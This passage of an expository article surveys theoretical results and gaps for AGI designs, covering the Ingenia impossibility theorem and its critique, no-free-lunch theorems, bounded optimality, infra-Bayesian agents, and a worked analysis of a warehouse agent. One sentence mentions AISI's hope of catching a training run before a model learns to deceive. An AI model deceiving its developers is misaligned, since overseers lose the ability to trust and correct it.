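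They suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe. The 20-state world has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 outcomes). With up to a thousand attempts per goal, repeated halving finds each switching point in about ten questions, so finding all of them takes about 20,000. A realistic environment has far more states, and the agent usually sees only part of it, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

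The older good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is often cited for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that certain optimal controllers don't act at random, so a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model". *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) adds that the theorem covers only optimal control, although good enough control would often be enough. The newer theorem improves on both points, since it recovers a model that makes predictions and it covers imperfect agents.

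### The Ingenia theorem

If a general agent has to learn how its world works, training it can't be easier than training an accurate world model. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a much stronger limit, that no feasible procedure can produce human-like AI by learning from data.

Their theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

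- She can draw as many pairs of a situation and a behaviour as she likes from a distribution D, and she has a size limit K.
- She has to find a program A, at most K bits long, whose behaviour is appropriate in a new situation s with probability at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. The fraction is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With two behaviours, one of them appropriate, and a situation described in 100 bits, a margin of 1/n² would mean being right 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia also needs only a non-negligible probability of success.

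The proof connects this problem to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which we get samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. We are promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and we have to determine which is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on these samples several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If a good program exists, the method would find one that beats chance, and otherwise every program would fail the test. So her method would give us a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

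But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general algorithm, and if they are right, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call it astronomically unlikely that any AI system built in the next few decades will be like a human mind. They describe current systems as "decoys" that proper testing would show to be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building a mind in parts would not help, because a feasible way to learn the parts and put them together would also be a feasible way to learn the whole.

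### Arbitrary data and human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof and the conclusion are about different distributions. The proof shows that for every fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails. The conclusion requires every fast method to fail on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour, which the proof does not show.

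The gap is in the reduction, which gives Dr. Ingenia's method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. These samples need not resemble human behaviour, so a method that learned human behaviour perfectly could fail on them without contradiction. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution", which is far more than a builder of human-like AI needs.

He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the task of telling dark images from bright ones, where a dark image has an average brightness below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also imply that this easy task is infeasible to learn.

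The proof could be defended on the grounds that it allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this restriction important, but argues that it still allows far too many distributions. These include behaviour produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly work out from its output.

A better defence starts from the paper's assumption that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. Human behaviour might then include the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation, and that these steps would be in the data and could make learning much easier. People also mostly use algorithms that somebody has already written down. Hiding the key to a code from the learner could create an unlearnable task, but a machine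 that failed at it would be no less human-like.

Van Rooij and colleagues explain the apparent success of current AI by saying that rigorous tests reveal serious errors. Those errors don't support their conclusion, because a system can make serious errors and still do better than chance. A language model that guessed the next token at random from 50,000 would match a human writer's choice 0.002% of the time, and real models do far better. No finite test can contradict a theorem about ever longer situations, but the models' performance makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which every fast method fails.

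Guerzhoy acknowledges that the objection doesn't show that human-like AI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### A hard problem with easy instances

Suppose we want to put 4,000 guests in three rooms so that no two rivals share a room. This problem is NP-hard in general, so we don't expect any fast algorithm to solve it for every possible list of rivals.

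Now suppose a coin toss decides, for each pair of guests, whether they are rivals. A program can divide the guests into 1,000 groups of four and check the six pairs in each group. If all six are rivals, the four guests need four rooms, so the answer for the whole party is no. Each group has a 1 in 64 chance of this, so the chance that it happens in no group is (63/64)^1000, or about one in 7 million. By checking 6,000 pairs, the program therefore solves nearly every such instance of an NP-hard problem almost instantly.

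Whether the shortcut works depends on how the list came about. If each guest has only about five rivals, four mutual rivals are very unlikely, so the program will probably find nothing. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard on nearly every instance. So a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy or hard on our own instances. Guerzhoy makes the same point with SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. SAT is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if every condition involves at most two variables.

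### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems are meant to apply to every learner. As Brcic and Yampolskiy put it, if all possible problems are equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well. This holds no matter how much computing power the learner has.

A heater that is either on or off at each of 1,000 temperatures could follow any of 2^1000 patterns. If all the patterns are equally likely, testing the heater at ten temperatures gives no information about the other 990, because every combination of on and off at those 990 is still equally likely. No learner can then predict them better than a coin toss.

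But suppose we know the heater is on below some cutoff and off above it. Only 1,001 patterns remain, and we can find the right one with ten tests by halving the range each time. The theorem is still true, but its assumption no longer holds. Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that free lunches exist once a problem has more structure. Solomonoff's prior provides one by giving more weight to patterns with short programs. Guerzhoy cites convolutional networks, which learn images well because their design suits the structure of natural images.

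Dr. Ingenia's problem already has some structure, because a short program that solves it is guaranteed to exist. If that program is at most 1,000 bits long and always right, then by a standard bound from learning theory, about 70,000 examples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a program that is right 99% of the time. She has enough data. Her difficulty is that the bound assumes she can search through all the programs up to that length, and there are more than 2^1000 of them.

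Knowing that a short program exists therefore answers the objection from the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't make the search feasible. A feasible search needs more structure, such as the heater's cutoff, which makes the right pattern quick to find as well as short to describe. Nobody knows whether human behaviour has enough structure of this kind. Guerzhoy points out that proving it doesn't would first require a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour.

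## Why the gap exists and how to analyse a new proposal

Nobody has proved that a buildable version of any AGI design, from AIXI to Hyperon, would do well across a wide range of tasks. For each design, the table gives the strongest result, the assumption that result depends on, and an important unproved claim.

| Design | What it specifies | Tool | Strongest result | Main assumption | Still unproved |
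|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Everything except the universal machine and the weight of future rewards | Computability and learning theory | Its predictor's total error has a limit | A computable world | Good choices, which fail under some universal machines |
| AIXI-like agents with a reflective oracle | Beliefs and rule of choice | Computability and game theory | Agents can have accurate beliefs about their equals | An imaginary oracle | The same for agents with limited computing |
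| Gödel machine | The rule for accepting rewrites | Logic | Every rewrite beats waiting for another | Correct axioms | That it ever accepts a rewrite |
| Transformer with chain of thought | The network, but not its weights | Complexity theory | Polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P | Idealised attention and growing precision | That training finds the weights, except for one family of tasks |
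| LeCun's agent | Six modules, some without an algorithm | Learning theory | Training recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection | Independent Gaussian variables | Anything about the configurator, the critic or the whole agent |
| Active inference | The objective, given a world model | Learning theory | Regret grows roughly with the square root of time | Tuned curiosity and an accurate grouping of observations | The same when the agent has to learn the grouping |
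| NARS | Inference rules, memory and priorities | Almost none | A hard question cannot paralyse the system | Priorities that fade | That more time gives better answers |
| Hyperon | A shared graph and a list of processes | Category theory | Some processes can run as a fold and an unfold (stated without proof) | A graph that stays the same | That the processes help each other |
| ACT-R | Buffers and rules | Formal semantics | A test finds rules that conflict | Models that always stop | That the final answer is right |
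| Soar | Working memory and rule learning | Complexity theory | Matching learned rules can be cheap | One value per attribute | How much ability this costs |
| Any general agent | Only how well it performs | Learning theory | Its behaviour reveals the world's transition probabilities | A finite, fully visible world without traps | The same for ordinary goals |

### Explanations for the gap

Some designs are too vague for anyone to state a theorem about them. LeCun's design supports this explanation. It had no proofs in 2022, but once LeJEPA reduced the training of the design's perception module to one simple objective, researchers could prove which representations are optimal. The configurator still has neither an algorithm nor a theorem. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which reviews ideas for using neuroscience to make AI safer.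 Many of the proposals were "in embryonic form", so the review first makes the more conceptual ones specific enough to evaluate.

But a missing part doesn't always prevent a theorem. The lower bound on regret for the lever machine holds for every possible scorer, and the limit on a single pass through a transformer holds for every setting of its weights. A guarantee does need a standard and a class of environments. NARS lacks theorems because there is no agreed class of histories over which to measure its answers. Vagueness about its parts can't be the reason, since it exists as working code.

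Interaction between parts is another obstacle, because modules that are stable alone can be unstable together. Interaction doesn't explain AIXI's problems, because AIXI is a single calculation. The obstacle can sometimes be overcome, as the pairwise test for ACT-R's rules shows.

Researchers can also build systems faster than they can analyse them. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Communications of the ACM some years ago that experiments with deep neural networks had "far outpaced theoretical analysis". This is still true of transformers. Theory is ahead of experiment for AIXI and the Gödel machine, whose theorems are about agents that nobody has built.

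*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda, argues that current systems need a theory of training, without which developers are building AGI by trial and error. Developers control a few settings, such as the learning rate and the order of the data, which shape billions of parameters. Infinitely many functions fit the same training data but behave differently on other inputs. Two runs with the same architecture can therefore end differently, with one model memorising its examples and the other learning a general rule. AISI hopes to find a few measurable quantities that predict where a run is heading, so that developers could intervene before, for example, a model learned to deceive.

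AISI's list of unexplained practices includes basic ones. Researchers don't fully know why some batch sizes work better than others, or whether the noise from small-batch training helps the model or is just a by-product of saving computation. AISI would accept either an explanation or reasonable assurance that the gap doesn't matter. At present, proofs about training usually provide neither, because they cover simplified methods. For instance, the proof that gradient descent can learn to write a chain of thought is about a one-layer network.

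Weak rewards for analysis may help explain the gap, but there is little evidence for this. The physicist Adriano Barra told the same magazine that people who apply AI in banking or security "don't care about theories; they just want to be paid", but that is one person's impression. Barra also thought that theory could save money, because designers who now try one layer size after another would waste less electricity. Many theorems about joint-embedding models have appeared since late 2025, which suggests that researchers will do the analysis once the target is precise enough.

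A principled rejection of theory explains the gap for NARS at most, and only in part. Wang rejects computation theory as a foundation, but he wants a theory of AI. In *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2012) proposes that such a theory should be correct, concrete and compact, and he blames the lack of one on "theoretical nihilism". The online reading notes *Artificial Intelligence*, by bpanthi977, summarise the chapter as saying that researchers face a well-known difficulty and have not made enough effort to overcome it. The notes also mention an argument, traced to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, that a theory of AI is impossible by definition, because people stop calling a process AI once they understand it. This argument is only about the word "AI", since a regret bound for a lever-puller holds whether or not people call the lever-puller AI.

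Some guarantees people want cannot exist. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes full asymptotic optimality from a weak version, in which the agent's shortfall only has to shrink to zero on average over time. The paper proves that no deterministic agent can be asymptotically optimal in the full sense, which doesn't rule out agents that act at random, such as Thompson sampling. It also proves that, for some ways of discounting, an agent satisfying the weak version exists but isn't computable. When a guarantee is impossible, researchers have to change the standard or the class of environments.

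### Architectures as diagrams

A common language would make it easier to compare designs and see what each one lacks. In March 2026, de los Riscos and colleagues proposed one based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures connect and translate into each other. They describe an architecture in three layers:

- The syntax layer contains the modules and the permitted connections between them.
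- The knowledge layer contains the kinds of knowledge an agent can hold and the operations it can perform on them.
- The constraint layer links the other two and contains the laws that any implementation must obey.

For reinforcement learning, the syntax layer has three components. A policy chooses an action from the current state and some stored parameters, the environment returns an experience, and an update changes the parameters. The knowledge layer has one store and one operation that updates it. The constraints require that the store estimates future reward, that estimates for successive steps agree with each other, that the policy depends on these estimates, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

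The other case studies are causal reinforcement learning, schema-based learning and AIXI. Causal reinforcement learning adds an explicit model of causes. A schema-based agent keeps its knowledge in many separate units, which it can create, combine and delete, so learning in one need not disturb the others. AIXI has simple wiring, with one loop from history to action and back, but a very rich knowledge layer that holds every computable environment and its weight.

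De los Riscos and colleagues check one agent in detail, which stores a table of estimated rewards and satisfies all four constraints. But if a neural network replaces the table, the agent generally fails the exact condition that links syntax to knowledge. For example, suppose the estimates for two actions are θ and 2θ, where θ is a shared weight that starts at 0. An experience with the first action should raise its estimate to 0.5. A table would leave the second estimate at 0, but the network has to set θ to 0.5, which raises the second estimate to 1. De los Riscos and colleagues suggest replacing the exact condition with an approximate one, which they have not yet formulated. Until they do, the framework excludes most modern reinforcement learners.

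The paper also acknowledges that the framework hasn't yet been fully used to derive non-trivial results. An appendix states theorems that are still to be proved. One is that AIXI cannot be split into independent modules. Another is that agents from two architectures can be combined if their architectures' constraints are compatible, though showing this compatibility may be the hard part.

Another planned theorem would rank architectures by power, with A at or below B if A fits inside B. For this to work, two architectures that each fit inside the other must be equivalent, which is not true of mathematical objects in general. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, can be shrunk to fit inside the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and the second set already lies inside the first. But the two are not equivalent as ordered sets, because only the first has a smallest number.

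The framework's most practical idea is a certificate for applying an existing theorem to an agent. The certificate consists of the theorem, a translation of its terms into the agent's parts, and evidence that the agent meets the theorem's conditions. De los Riscos and colleagues plan to rewrite the mathematics of this part, but the idea is useful without it.

### The best program for a given machine

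An older proposal changes the standard an agent has to meet. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that AI had relied on an ideal no real agent can satisfy. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but working out that action takes time. Many AI designs settle for an agent that would *eventually* find the right action. By that standard, a chess program can be rational even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

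An agent could also try to work out how much thinking each decision deserves, but this calculation takes time too, and is often harder than the decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs. If L is the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the utility that program l achieves on M in environment E, then a bounded-optimal agent runs

the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E).

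For example, suppose a decision loses 2 units of value for every second of delay, and the machine can run three programs:

| Program | Time | Value before delay | Value after delay | Value on a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored answer | 0 s | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Short search | 5 s | 80 | 70 | 79 |
| Full search | 60 s | 100 | −20 | 88 |

The short search is bounded-optimal on the first machine, and the full search is bounded-optimal on the faster one. Limits can also change which kind of behaviour is best. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem about the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Agents with unlimited computation always defect in equilibrium, but if their memory is limited, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

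Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with an automated mail-sorting facility. For harder cases they define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which requires a program to do at least as well as any other program on hard enough problems but lets it use a machine that is faster by a constant factor. Such a factor is enough to handle an unknown deadline. A program can solve the problem with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and when time runs out, give its latest finished answer, which always comes from a run that had at least a quarter of the total time.

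Bounded optimality is a better target than AIXI for anyone who wants to build something, because at least one program on the machine meets it if the set of programs is finite. Finding that program is difficult because the designer faces the same enormous search as Dr. Ingenia and also has to know the environment well enough to score the candidates. Training a neural network is a search of this kind, but nobody has shown that it ends near the best program.

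### Starting from the guarantee

Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and later revised it. She starts with the guarantees that a theory of agents should provide, then looks for hypotheses and algorithms that make those guarantees possible. She takes AIXI as a rough first model and asks what would have to change for an agent with limited computing power to do nearly as well as possible in every environment of a class.

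The class has to be rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough to plan in. A world of 20 objects, each with 10 possible conditions, has 10²⁰ states. No algorithm can go through them one by one, even though an object-by-object description of the world is short. Kosoy is looking for languages in which a short description also makes planning fast. AISI lists this as an open problem because it wants proofs about agents that can run on real hardware.

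The most developed part of the agenda deals with cases where the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world, which is normal for an embedded agent. In such cases, an ordinary Bayesian agent can become confident in a wrong hypothesis.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Suppose a delivery van can take a ring road, which takes 30 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 20 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed. The bridge operator's decisions are too complicated for the van's software to model, except that the bridge never closes on Sundays. A Bayesian agent has to assign a probability of closure to each of the other days, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "open on Sundays, and anything on other days". It judges each route by the worst case this hypothesis allows, so it takes the bridge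 on Sundays and the ring road on other days.

The corresponding regret compares the agent's reward with the best that a true partial description guarantees. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves bounds on this regret for choices like the lever machine. In one special case, regret over N rounds is at most of order D²√N, up to logarithmic factors, where D is a dimension that measures the size of the problem. Earlier work shows that a better bound, of order D√N, is possible in that case. The paper leaves open when its algorithm can run efficiently.

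*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) applies the approach to worlds with states. In one class of its hypotheses, each state has a recommended action. The hypothesis predicts that this action's score, which combines the reward with a value for the next state, will on average reach a minimum. It makes no prediction about other actions. An agent could follow these recommendations without modelling the rest of the world.

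Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal chances, and on red the agent can either take a certain reward of 0.4 or make a bet. Under hypothesis A, green gives a reward of 1 and the bet gives 0. Under hypothesis B, green gives 0 and the bet gives 1. A plan to bet if the light is red has an expected reward of 0.5 under both hypotheses, while a plan to take the 0.4 has an expected reward of only 0.2 under B. But once the light is red, the bet's worst case is 0, so a naive agent takes the 0.4 instead.

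*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update avoids this. For each hypothesis, the agent keeps a credit for the reward it would have received in the branch that didn't happen. Hypothesis A gets a credit of 0.5 for green, and B gets none. Betting is then still worth 0.5 in the worst case, while the sure reward is worth 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan.

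Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents when the environment contained uncertainty that those agents could not assign a probability to, and it found the highest-paying strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent is designed to do well in the worst case, so it could still get less reward than a Bayesian agent on average. It also handles only problems without states, which leaves out nearly everything an AGI would have to do.

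### Analysing an invented agent

Suppose a company proposes an agent that fetches items in a warehouse. The agent consists of a language model, a memory and a planner, and the company claims that it "keeps getting better with experience".

The first step is to write down the interface, which means what the agent observes, what it can do, and what its parts pass to each other. This agent receives a request for an item. The memory stores notes such as "the drill is on shelf 12" and returns the five that best match the request, breaking ties at random. Given these notes and any situation, the language model suggests three actions and predicts their results. The planner uses the suggestions to build all 81 possible four-action plans and picks at random among those the model predicts will succeed. After each job, the agent saves a note of where it found the item.

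The next step is to fix the environment class and the resources. In this example, the warehouse has 50 items, each equally likely to be requested, and exactly one of the 81 plans works for each job. The agent may call the language model up to 100 times per job. Planning four steps ahead takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls, which is within the limit, but planning five steps ahead would take 121.

The next step is to ask what each component must do if the others work perfectly. The memory has to supply the item's current location, and the model has to predict correctly whether a plan will succeed. The planner only has to find a plan that the model predicts will succeed, and it always finds one if one exists, because it checks every plan. The memory and the model therefore need the most attention.

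The claim determines which tool to choose. "Better with experience" is a claim about learning, so it calls for learning theory, while a question about whether the agent can plan in time would need complexity theory. If an existing theorem seems to fit, the next step is to write a certificate for it. For example, UCB-1's regret bound could cover the choice between two routes through the warehouse, but only with evidence that each route's chance of being clear stays fixed.

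The next step is to try to prove or refute a small claim, such as that the memory becomes more reliable as it collects notes. If items never move, this is true, because the chance that nobody has yet requested a particular item keeps falling. After 200 jobs it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If items do move, the claim is false, because old and new notes about the drill match a request for it equally well. Once the memory has notes of ten different locations, the five notes it returns include the current location only half the time. With 50 locations, this falls to a tenth.

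The designers could repair this by keeping only the latest note for each item. If an item has a 1% chance of moving after each job, its latest note is right for about two thirds of requests. More experience won't raise this figure, because the agent learns where an item is only when somebody asks for it.

Good components may still fail together, so the analysis should also cover how they combine. Suppose the memory always supplies the right location, and the model judges each plan correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. On average, the model will wrongly approve 1.6 of the 80 bad plans. The planner can't distinguish these from the good one, so the agent chooses the good plan in only about 49% of jobs. A guarantee for the whole agent needs a much stricter condition on the model. If each bad plan has at most a 0.06% chance of approval, the chance that the model approves any of the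 80 is below 5%, whether or not its errors are independent.

Feedback between the parts also needs checking, because the notes influence the plans, and the plans determine what the agent sees and writes down next. If the agent saved the model's predictions as notes without checking them, one wrong prediction could mislead it on later jobs.

The last step is to name an experiment that could contradict the analysis. If the right action is always among the suggestions and the agent always knows the item's location, the analysis predicts success in about 85% of jobs with two suggestions per step, 49% with three and 19% with four. The designers might well expect more suggestions to help. If the agent still succeeds in 85% of jobs with four suggestions, the model's errors must be rarer than 2% or tend to occur together, and the analysis has to change.
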